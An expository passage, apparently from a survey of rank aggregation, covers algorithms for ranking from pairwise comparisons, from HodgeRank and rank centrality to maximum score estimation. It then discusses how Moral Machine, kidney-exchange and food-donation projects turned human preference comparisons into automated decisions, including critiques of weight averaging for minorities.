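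Two of the five algorithms are new to this account. *Rank centrality*, which is related to Google's PageRank, uses a random walk that steps from alternative i to alternative j with probability proportional to p_ji. The walk tends towards winners, and the algorithm ranks alternatives by the share of time spent at each. It uses the equations of the fair bets method, with win fractions in place of counts. *HodgeRank* is a least squares method. The version that recovers Bradley–Terry rankings fits score differences to the log-odds, log(p_ij/p_ji), whereas the tournament theorists' version used average results. The other three are the Borda count on win fractions, Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood, and a support-vector method that Rajkumar and Agarwal devised.

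| Algorithm | Bradley–Terry | Low noise | Generalised low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank centrality | yes | no | no |
| HodgeRank | yes | no | no |
| Borda count on win fractions | yes | yes | no |
| Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood | yes | yes | no |
| Support-vector method | yes | yes | yes |

A "yes" means the algorithm finds the best ranking, given enough data, whenever the condition holds. Rajkumar and Agarwal also gave bounds on how many comparisons each algorithm needs.

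A small example explains the failures under low noise. Suppose a beats b in 60 of 100 comparisons, c beats a in 95 of 100, and c beats b in 80 of 100. The majority order is c, a, b, which is also the order by total wins (175, 65 and 60). Rank centrality's random walk spends 77% of its time at c, 14% at b and 9% at a, so it ranks b above a. HodgeRank gives the same order, with scores of 1.44 for c, −0.60 for b and −0.85 for a. Both methods give much weight to the results against the strong c, which b beat 20 times and a only 5. HodgeRank does so because log-odds change quickly when the win rate is near 0 or 1, so the difference between 5% and 20% outweighs a's direct win over b.

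Rajkumar and Agarwal found it surprising that Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood succeeds under low noise even though the model may not hold. Zermelo had already shown that fitting the model to win fractions gives the Borda order, so the method succeeds and fails where the Borda count does.

The support-vector method searches for the weights α directly. For every pair of alternatives, it subtracts the loser's list of win fractions against all opponents from the majority winner's list. It then looks for weights that make the weighted sum of each difference positive by as wide a margin as possible, and scores each alternative by the weighted sum of its win fractions. In Condorcet's election, one suitable choice is weight 1 for Peter and Paul as opponents and weight 0 for Jack. The scores are then proportional to 41 for Peter, 40 for Paul and 33 for Jack, which is the majority order. Peter's and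 Paul's scores ignore votes about Jack, as Condorcet had wanted when comparing the two.

Rajkumar and Agarwal's experiments agreed with the theory. Their generalised condition is very weak, because there are as many weights as alternatives. If the matrix of win probabilities is invertible, weights can be chosen to produce any scores, so almost every acyclic table qualifies. The weights can also be negative, so that losing to a certain opponent raises an alternative's score. The method recovers majorities, but there is less reason to regard its scores as measures of quality than those from a Bradley–Terry fit.

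Close majorities also take many comparisons to learn. If researchers asked randomly chosen voters from Condorcet's electorate, they would need about 18,000 comparisons of Peter and Paul for the sample majority to favour Peter with 95% confidence. The Borda total would put Paul ahead with the same confidence after about 370 comparisons per pair. Any method that always follows the majority needs the larger sample.

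Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, made the case for counting wins without any condition on the probabilities. They call their algorithm the Copeland method, but it ranks alternatives by comparisons won, not by majority victories, which makes it a form of the Borda count. Every pair has the same chance p of being compared in each of r rounds. Let Δ be the gap in average win probability between the k-th and (k+1)-th of n alternatives. If

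$$\Delta \ge 8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npr}},$$

counting wins identifies the top k with an error probability of at most n^(−14). If the gap is below one seventh of the square root, every method fails on some input with probability at least 1/7.

Shah and Wainwright's result needs no condition on the probabilities because they define the correct ranking as the order of average win probabilities, or Borda order, rather than the majority order. The two orders agree under Bradley–Terry but differ in Condorcet's election, where the Borda order puts Paul first. Their theorem shows that counting wins is a nearly optimal way to estimate the Borda order, but does not establish that the Borda order is the right target.

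### When majorities form a cycle

All three conditions require majorities to follow a set of scores, so none can hold on cyclic data. Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues (2015), in *Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences*, therefore set a weaker goal. Even if lower-ranked alternatives form a cycle, there may be a Condorcet winner, and it is natural to want that alternative first. If there is none, voting theory has several ways to choose a set of leading alternatives. The *top cycle* is the smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it, and the *Copeland set* contains the alternatives that beat the most others by majority.

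Rajkumar and colleagues showed that existing algorithms can fail to put such alternatives at the top. Four of the five algorithms in the table fail in Condorcet's election. The Borda count, Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood, rank centrality and HodgeRank all put Paul first, although Peter is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. The support-vector method gets this election right, but its guarantee does not hold when majorities form a cycle, because no weights can satisfy them all.

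Rajkumar and colleagues proposed new algorithms that provably rank Condorcet winners, top cycles and other such sets first, and they bounded the number of comparisons required. Copeland's rule shows why this is possible. It ranks alternatives by their number of majority victories, and no other alternative can match a Condorcet winner's total. The rule ignores the size of each majority, which led the other methods to choose Paul.

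Another response to cycles is to build a model that can represent them. Researchers had tried this by giving each alternative several numbers instead of one utility, but the likelihoods of these models can have several peaks, so a fitting algorithm may stop at the wrong one. A concave log-likelihood would prevent this. Suppose each alternative i has a list of parameters λ_i, and i beats j with probability f(λ_i, λ_j). The log-likelihood is concave for any data if log f is concave, but Makhijani and Ugander (2018) proved in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that the model then cannot represent a majority cycle.

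A short argument shows why. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability above one half. Average the three parameter pairs (λ_a, λ_b), (λ_b, λ_c) and (λ_c, λ_a). Both entries of the average equal the mean m of the three lists, and concavity gives

$$\log f(m,m) \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[\log f(\lambda_a,\lambda_b) + \log f(\lambda_b,\lambda_c) + \log f(\lambda_c,\lambda_a)\bigr] > \log \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

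But two alternatives with the same parameters m must have even odds against each other, so f(m, m) is one half. The same argument rules out cycles of any length.

The theorem does not apply to a model with a separate probability for every pair, because its parameters describe pairs rather than individual alternatives. Such a model has a concave log-likelihood and can represent any cycle, but it makes no prediction about a pair that nobody has compared.

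Makhijani and Ugander accepted a likelihood with several peaks and proposed a model based on voting. Each alternative has three attributes, and it wins a comparison if it scores higher on at least two of them after random noise is added. Three alternatives with attributes (1, 3, −1), (−1, 1, 3) and (3, −1, 1) form a cycle, since each beats the next on two attributes. Multiplying all attributes by a large number makes every win in the cycle almost certain.

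They also counted how often cycles occur in practice. Among the 35 characters of the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*, 476 of the 6,545 possible triples were cyclic, or 7%. Among 100 jokes rated by users of a recommendation system, 90 of 161,700 were. Three of seven election datasets had no cycles, and the other four had between 3 and 18 cyclic triples. Cycles were rare in most of these data, but PMC as defined does not apply to a dataset with even one cyclic triple, which rules out four of the seven elections.

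For the video game, the extra attributes left the predicted win probabilities largely the same as those of a one-dimensional Thurstone model. In the fitted model's strongest cycle, the weakest link had a win probability of only 0.59.

### Assuming only that a majority order exists

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator*, returned to acyclic majorities and dropped every other assumption about the probabilities. Their assumption, *weak stochastic transitivity*, is that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller utility models also assume that i then beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. They therefore rule out win probabilities of 0.9 for i over j, 0.9 for j over k and 0.6 for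 i over k, which weak stochastic transitivity permits.

Their *maximum score estimator* chooses the ranking π with the largest total of net wins,

$$\sum_{i \text{ above } j \text{ in } \pi} (n_{ij} - n_{ji}),$$

which is the ranking that Condorcet's noise model makes most probable. Zhang and Chen took the idea from a 1970s estimator in economics. If the observed majorities form a ranking, the estimator returns it, so it satisfies PMC directly and not just with unlimited data.

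Zhang and Chen let the number of alternatives grow while limiting the number of comparisons per pair. Each pair's win probability then stays uncertain, and the observed majorities may contain cycles even if the true ones do not. They proved that the share of misordered pairs still goes to zero if the win probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from one half, the comparisons are not too sparse, and all pairs have similar chances of being compared.

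Simulations compared the estimator with three other methods, including Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of two methods put in the wrong order. In the two-group case, the better player wins 75% to 85% of games within a group but 65% to 75% across groups.

| True probabilities | Players | Bradley–Terry | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, weakly transitive | 100 | 8.41 | 1.66 |
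| Two groups, weakly transitive | 500 | 5.37 | 0.29 |
| Bradley–Terry | 100 | 3.16 | 5.45 |
| Bradley–Terry | 500 | 1.40 | 2.50 |

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the estimator that doesn't assume it makes over 70% more errors than the Bradley–Terry fit. Zhang and Chen call this loss of accuracy slight, which is fair in absolute terms. When only weak transitivity holds, the estimator does far better than the Bradley–Terry fit, and its advantage grows with the number of players.

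Zhang and Chen also ranked 875 professional tennis players using men's matches from 2000 to 2018. Bradley–Terry put Andy Roddick fifth and Lleyton Hewitt eleventh, and the maximum score estimator reversed them. Each had beaten the other seven times. Roddick had won five of nine matches against Novak Djokovic, who was first in both rankings, and Bradley–Terry gives much credit for that. But Roddick had won only one of six matches against Andre Agassi and one of five against Juan Martín del Potro, while Hewitt had won at least half of his matches against each. Zhang and Chen consider the maximum score ranking more sensible, though there is no true ranking to check it against. The case resembles the dispute over Peter and Paul, with Djokovic in Jack's place.

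The main drawback is computation. There are n! possible rankings of n players, and finding the best one is the same NP-hard problem that led Duchi and colleagues to surrogate losses. Zhang and Chen start from a smoothed version of the objective, then rearrange three neighbouring players at a time until no such change improves the total. This search may not find the best ranking, but their theorem only requires one that scores at least as well as the true ranking. The search found such a ranking more than 95% of the time in simulations, though they say its performance in other settings is unclear.

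The estimator also outputs only a ranking, without utilities. Under weak transitivity, the relation between score gap and win probability can differ for every pair, so the data cannot determine the scores, and the ranking does not predict how often one player will beat another.

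## Moral Machine judgments turned into a voting system, 2017 and 2018

Most of the methods described so far rank a fixed list of alternatives, but some decisions have no such list. A self-driving car whose brakes have failed could face almost any mix of passengers and pedestrians, probably one that nobody has been asked about. To learn from comparisons in such cases, researchers have to predict preferences from the features of each outcome.

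A very large dataset of this kind comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes its design. Each dilemma shows a car that must kill one of two groups, and the visitor chooses which. A group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a boy, a pregnant woman, a male executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve test six contrasts twice each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of characters. The site also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

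The site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories when Awad and colleagues published their results. Its visitors chose to take part and are not a representative sample of their countries' populations. Every dilemma treats the deaths as certain, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) published the first work using the Moral Machine data, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Two of them, Ritesh Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia, later co-wrote the 2020 study of axioms. The team had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, and wanted to automate the decisions, not just study how people make them. They intended their system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle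 what to do.

### One set of weights per person

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome x by 22 features: the number of characters of each of the 20 types, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. A 23rd feature, the total number of characters, is the sum of the 20 counts, so it does not change what a linear model can represent. The features do not include whether the car has to swerve.

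A person's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of its features, β·x, where β is that person's list of weights. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the person prefers x to y with probability

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\bigl(\beta \cdot (x - y)\bigr),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The system then has four steps:

1. *Data collection*: people compare pairs of outcomes.
2. *Learning*: maximum likelihood gives each person i a list of weights β_i.
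3. *Summarisation*: the average of these lists, β̄, becomes the summary model.
4. *Aggregation*: when a dilemma arises, a voting rule picks a winner from the preferences that β̄ implies. In practice this means choosing the outcome with the highest β̄·x.

Because β̄·x is the average of everyone's β_i·x, the system chooses the outcome with the highest average utility. Unlike pooling, it applies the noise model to one person at a time and combines people with different values only in the third step.

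The third step exists because a car has a split second to decide and cannot consult 1.3 million models. Ideally, the summary would reproduce the average of everyone's probabilities for each ranking. Those probabilities have no explicit formula, so Noothigattu and colleagues matched utilities instead. They averaged people's random utilities for each outcome and looked for the single model closest to the result in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Apart from terms that do not depend on β, the divergence is

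$$\bigl(\bar\beta \cdot x - \beta \cdot x\bigr)^2,$$

which is smallest at β = β̄. This proves that averaging the weights is the way to match average utility. But it takes for granted that average utility is the right target, and that different people's utilities share a common scale.

The scale of the weights is also a practical problem. With 14 answers and 23 weights, some list of weights will usually agree with all of a person's answers, and always will if the 14 differences x − y are linearly independent. Doubling those weights makes the answers even more probable, so the estimate has no finite value. Noothigattu and colleagues specify plain maximum likelihood, with no penalty on large weights, so for many respondents the size of the fitted weights presumably depended on when the software stopped. This affects the average because someone whose weights are twice as large has twice the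 influence on it.

### Why the voting rule drops out

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that for their summary model the choice of voting rule hardly matters.

The summary model gives a probability to each ranking of the outcomes on offer. One can read these probabilities as an electorate in which a ranking with probability 30% has the support of 30% of voters. A voting rule then selects one or more winners. The theorem covers every rule with three properties:

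- *Anonymous*: only the share of voters behind each ranking counts.
- *Neutral*: renaming the alternatives renames the winners in the same way.
- *Monotonic*: if voters move a winner up, it still wins, and no loser becomes a winner.

Plurality (the alternative ranked first most often wins), the Borda count and Copeland's rule all qualify. Under either a Thurstone–Mosteller or a Plackett–Luce model, every such rule includes the alternative with the highest utility among its winners. Plackett–Luce extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings by drawing the first place, then the second from the remaining alternatives, and so on, with probabilities proportional to e^u, where u is an alternative's utility.

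The proof uses a relation called *swap-dominance*. An alternative a swap-dominates b if every ranking that places a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. The table shows a Plackett–Luce model in which e^u is 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c.

| a above b | Probability | a and b exchanged | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 33.3% | b, a, c | 25.0% |
| a, c, b | 16.7% | b, c, a | 8.3% |
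| c, a, b | 10.0% | c, b, a | 6.7% |

Each row favours a, so a swap-dominates b.

The first half of the proof shows that higher utility always produces this pattern. Suppose a has mean utility μ_a and b has mean μ_b, with μ_a ≥ μ_b, and the two random utilities take values s and t, with s ≥ t. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the density for a getting s and b getting t, divided by the density for the reverse, is

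$$e^{2(s-t)(\mu_a - \mu_b)} \ge 1.$$

Summing the probability over all the utilities that produce each ranking shows that the ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

The second half of the argument shows that if a swap-dominates b, then a wins whenever b wins. Suppose instead that b wins and a loses. For each ranking with a above b, take the surplus of voters who hold it over those who hold the same ranking with a and b exchanged. If these voters move b up to just below a, then by monotonicity b still wins and a still loses. If they then move a down to b's original position, a still loses. The result is the original electorate with a and b exchanged throughout, so neutrality requires a to win, which is a contradiction. The alternative with the highest utility swap-dominates all the others, and some alternative has to win, so the one with the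 highest utility must be among the winners.

The proof is shorter for Borda and Copeland. Under the summary model, an alternative's Borda score is its total probability of beating the others, Σ_y Φ(μ_a − μ_y). This sum increases with μ_a, so the Borda order is the utility order, as in Zermelo's result for balanced schedules. Under Copeland's rule, a beats y exactly when μ_a > μ_y, so counting wins gives the same order.

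This also makes the two rules *stable*. A rule is stable if, whenever some winners from a set of outcomes remain in a subset, exactly those outcomes win in the subset. Neither rule is stable in general. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank x, u, v, y, w and the other half y, w, x, u, v. Borda gives x six points and y five. Without u and v, neither of which was winning, y leads x by three points to two. Copeland's winner also changes from x to y. A car would seem arbitrary if its choice between two outcomes depended on a third that it would reject anyway. Under the summary model this cannot happen with either rule, because β̄·x does not depend on which other outcomes are available.

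Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended these results using two weaker relations. In one, a dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. In the other, a dominates b if, for every k, a appears among the top k places at least as often as b. Eight majority-based rules, including Kemeny's, Dodgson's and minimax, then choose exactly the alternatives with the highest utility. So do all rules that award strictly more points for each higher place. The random utilities can follow Poisson, gamma or binomial distributions as well as normal ones. These rules are also stable in this setting. Fioravanti and colleagues think the agreement between different notions of dominance justifies choosing the highest-utility alternative, and suggest that designers could cite the rules' properties as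 reasons for a system's decision.

### Averaging can overrule a majority

That justification is weaker than it looks, because the rules agree only about the summary model. Before any rule is applied, averaging replaces a divided population with a single voter with one set of weights and some random noise. The rules can disagree about real electorates. In Condorcet's election, neither Peter nor Paul swap-dominates the other, and the winner depends on the rule.

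Suppose a car can spare either two people crossing illegally or one person crossing legally. The population has two groups, whose weights are in the table.

| | Weight per person spared | Weight for legal crossing | Utility gap in favour of the two | Chance of sparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 40% of people | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.1% |
| Average model | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 38% |

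If each person's own model votes, 56% of the votes are for sparing the two, and plurality, Borda and Copeland all give that result. If the weights are averaged first, all three rules give the opposite result, sparing the one. The theorem is correct in both cases but has no bearing on this difference, which comes from the decision to average the weights.

In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, large weights mean only that a person's answers are predictable. Someone who mechanically applies a rule such as "always spare the law-abiding" gets large weights, while someone who finds the dilemmas agonising and wavers gets small ones. The weights therefore don't show that the minority cares more about this choice, which is the reason a utilitarian might give for approving of the result.

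One remedy is to scale each person's weights to the same length before averaging, which in this example returns the decision to the majority. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this with stakeholders' preferences about transplants. It equates the result with maximising average welfare, and notes that this requires fixing a common normalisation first. Comparison data do not determine which normalisation makes different people's welfare comparable.

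Averaging satisfies two of the four axioms if the fitted weights are taken as given. It satisfies Pareto efficiency because if every person's utility is higher for x than for y, the average is too. It satisfies separability because if two populations each have a higher average utility for x than for y, so does the merged population. It violates PMC, as the example shows.

### How well the system matched its benchmark

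Noothigattu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people with ten weights each. The correct choice among five outcomes was the Borda winner when everyone's true model voted. To test the learning step, they fitted weights to the simulated answers of 20 people and had the fitted models vote. The fitted models chose the correct outcome 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per person and 92.4% with 100. Doubling the number of features lowered these figures to 74.6% and 88.2%. They tested averaging separately, using the true weights, and accuracy rose to 93.9% as the number of people grew.

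The simulation was a favourable test for averaging because each person's weights came from a normal distribution around a common centre. That distribution is symmetric, so the average person is also the median person on any pair of outcomes, and in a large population the majority always prefers the outcome that scores higher under the average weights. The reversal in the example above needs a lopsided population, in which a minority has stronger weights.

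For the real data, the average weights gave the same outcome as a Borda count in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. The Borda count used rankings drawn from randomly selected people's fitted models, not people's real votes, and Noothigattu and colleagues say they do not know what the 1.3 million people would have chosen collectively. With two outcomes, Borda is majority rule, so the result from the average weights differed from the majority of the fitted models in about 2% of these dilemmas.

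The likely reason is that people's fitted weights are similar. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of combining weights on three datasets, including the Moral Machine, and found that voters were fairly similar in all three. Awad and colleagues had likewise found that none of six personal characteristics, including age, religiosity and politics, divided respondents into groups with opposite preferences on any of the nine factors they measured. Countries did differ in how strong those preferences were. For instance, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in Latin America.

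In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tested how well linear utilities predict people's choices, using 15.2 million dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians. They fitted one model to everyone and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of choices, compared with 76.8% for a neural network. A table of the most common answer to each dilemma reached 80.4%, because people given the same dilemma often chose differently.

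So linearity does little harm on average, but it fails in recognisable cases. If a car must either stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally, the linear model adds the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and often sacrifices the person. In one such dilemma it predicted that 70% of people would sacrifice the person, but only 30% of 2,541 respondents did. A linear model also cannot respond to anything that both sides share. Adding a woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman leaves x − y unchanged, but respondents were harsher on the girl's side for crossing illegally when an adult was with her. Agrawal and colleagues largely confirmed this in a new experiment.

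Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons per person may be too few. In related work on food donations, some participants answered 100, and models of those participants predicted about 90% of answers. As a remedy, Noothigattu and colleagues point to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), which assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution shared by their group. Each person's answers then help to estimate everyone else's weights. Kim and colleagues trained their model on eight answers per person and predicted the other five. Its accuracy improved as they added more people, whereas the accuracy of a model that treated each person separately did not. The shared distribution also keeps the estimated weights finite, but it pulls the estimates for people who gave few answers towards their group's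 average, which can hide a minority's preferences.

Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that users may be poorly informed or answer carelessly, though they expect much of this noise to cancel out. That may be true of random errors but not of systematic ones. Agrawal and colleagues found a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% chose to kill the people. Careless clicking would push the split towards even, so it cannot explain the 99.4% result.

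They also worry about the features. Many people would object to a car that considers gender or profession, and the list cannot represent probabilities or degrees of injury. For the summarisation step, they suggest that using several models instead of one might be more accurate, but their theorem would then no longer apply and someone would have to decide how to combine the models.

### Minorities and strategic answers

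Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object that averaging gives minorities too little influence. They consider two groups, each with a weight vector of length 1 that all its members share. The minority is a share α of the population. Outcomes are random, with no direction in feature space more likely than another, so two weight vectors at an angle γ disagree about a fraction γ/180° of pairs.

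The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

$$\tan \psi = \frac{\alpha \sin\gamma}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\cos\gamma}.$$

The minority prevails in a fraction ψ/γ of the disputed cases. The table gives this fraction for minorities of two sizes.

| Angle between groups | Pairs in dispute | Won by a 40% minority | Won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
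| 60° | 33% | 39% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins a smaller share of cases than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the two groups' weights diverge. When the weights are exact opposites, the minority's weights shorten the average vector without changing its direction, so the majority wins every case.

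The results are worse for the minority if people answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals its own true preferences. Suppose the minority is 40% of the population and reports a vector at right angles to what the majority wants. If the majority tilts its report by 41.8° the other way, the sideways pulls cancel, since 0.6 × sin 41.8° = 0.4. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case in any equilibrium where each group reports a definite vector and neither gains by changing it. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true preferences is below

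$$180^\circ - \arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

which is 138° for a 40% minority. Beyond that, one group can always gain by changing its report. They argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate, provided they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

Moral Machine users had less opportunity to manipulate the result because they answered randomly generated dilemmas and could not submit weights directly, although the site showed them how their priorities compared with the average user's. Fixing every vector's length at 1 also removes the effect that let a minority win in the earlier example. When lengths differ, averaging can favour the majority or the minority.

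Feffer and colleagues judge averaging by proportionality, which conflicts with majority rule. If the same two groups voted on each dilemma separately, the minority would lose every dispute, so averaging gives it more influence than PMC would allow. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to exaggerate in their model, but the majority again wins every dispute. Using the weights of one person chosen at random gives each group its exact share on average and no reason to lie, but it leaves a life-and-death decision to chance.

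Baharav and colleagues found a proportional method that needs no lottery, the *angular mean*, which is the direction that minimises the average squared angle to people's weight vectors. With two groups, it minimises (1 − α)ψ² + α(γ − ψ)², which gives ψ = αγ, so the minority wins exactly its share of disputes. For any number of groups, they prove that each group agrees with the resulting rankings on at least its population share of pairs in the long run, again assuming that all directions are equally likely. If two groups are exact opposites, the method does this by giving weight to something that neither group cares about, which works much like tossing a coin.

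All five methods that Baharav and colleagues tested, including the ordinary average, were proportional on the original datasets. When they selected voters and outcomes to create more disagreement, the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the ordinary average. A voting rule that has no fixed weights and computes a new ranking for each batch of outcomes gave the best results.

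## Kidney exchange, food donations and votes cast by predictive models, 2018 to 2020

The Moral Machine system averaged everyone's weights because a car has only a split second to decide. Kidney exchanges, which match patients with donors, and food charities have more time, and two projects used pairwise comparisons for their decisions. One pooled hundreds of people's answers into a single model of kidney patients. The other fitted a model to each person and had the models vote on food donations.

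### One pooled model for kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such patient–donor pairs trade, so that each donor gives to another pair's patient. The matching algorithm looks for the set of trades with the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others, so one of the two type-B patients gets no kidney, and which one depends on details of the software.

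Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, broke such ties with moral judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first asked 100 workers which characteristics a kidney policy should and should not consider. Workers named age 80 times as something to consider (the instructions had used it as an example), health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. Freedman and colleagues left out the fourth characteristic, having dependents, which workers named 18 times. They gave each of the top three two possible values, which makes eight patient profiles. Another 289 workers then each compared all 28 pairs of profiles, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

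| Profile | Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
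| 7 | 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The weights come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers together. They are exponentials of utilities, scaled so that the largest is 1. The model therefore predicts that a worker picks profile 1 over profile 3 with probability 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%. Every worker judged every pair, so the data are balanced, and by Zermelo's result the order of the weights must match the order of total wins.

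Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each attribute multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. Being 70 multiplies it by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and past skin cancer by 0.29. (The published table seems to list these weights in the wrong row order, since the factors multiply correctly only after some rows change places.)

They simulated five years of daily matching twenty times to see who would gain and lose from the weights. The standard and weighted algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight profiles at about that rate, but the weighted one matched profile 1 nearly twice as often as profile 8. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

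Freedman and colleagues warn against reading the weights as measures of how important it is to save each patient. A ratio of Bradley–Terry weights gives only the odds that a respondent picks one patient over the other. Profile 1 has more than four times the weight of profile 3 because respondents favored it by about those odds, not because saving that patient is four times as important. If 90% of people choose one patient, that patient gets nine times the other's weight, whatever their reasons and however slight. If two patients differed only in that one had waited a day longer, nearly everyone might choose that patient, and the ratio would be very large even though the patients were almost identical.

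If the weights measured the value of saving each patient, saving one with profile 1 would count for more than saving four with profile 3, or 360 with profile 8. Nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes, so Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to choose between sets of trades with equal numbers of transplants. They then replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. The size of the gaps can matter in principle, since saving one patient with profile 1 and one with profile 8 scores higher than saving two with profile 3 under the fitted weights but lower under the evenly spaced ones. Such choices evidently made little difference in the simulations, where the matches depended on the order of the profiles, which a simple count of wins would also have given.

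Freedman and colleagues present all this as a proof of concept. They say a real exchange should consult patients, donors and surgeons, and use more than two ages.

### A model for each stakeholder

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and canteens offer the charity surplus food, its dispatchers choose which organisation receives each donation, and volunteers make the deliveries. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly without sending volunteers on much longer drives.

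The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The description of each organisation gave the travel time, the number of clients, the poverty, income and access to food in the clients' neighbourhood, and how recently and how often the organisation had received food. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions.

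Lee and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each participant, in which utility was a weighted sum of the features, as in the Moral Machine work. Neural networks and decision trees predicted answers less well. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Fifteen of them eventually chose between their rule and their fitted model, and ten chose the model.

For the fourteen participants with accuracy figures on 50 fresh comparisons, the fitted models correctly predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. Kahng, Lee and colleagues had put accuracy at about 90% in an earlier paper on the same project, *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), but only half of these fourteen models reached that level. The least accurate model, for one of the volunteers, got 56% right, hardly better than guessing.

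When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The system splits each group's share equally among its members, so the three employees hold almost half the votes. Under majority rule, they could decide between any two organisations if they agreed with each other and two or three others joined them. With the Borda count, the result also depends on how high the other twenty people rank each organisation.

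Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations, with 380 possible recipients, and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations received (0 is perfect equality, 100 is one recipient taking everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
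| Median household income there | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

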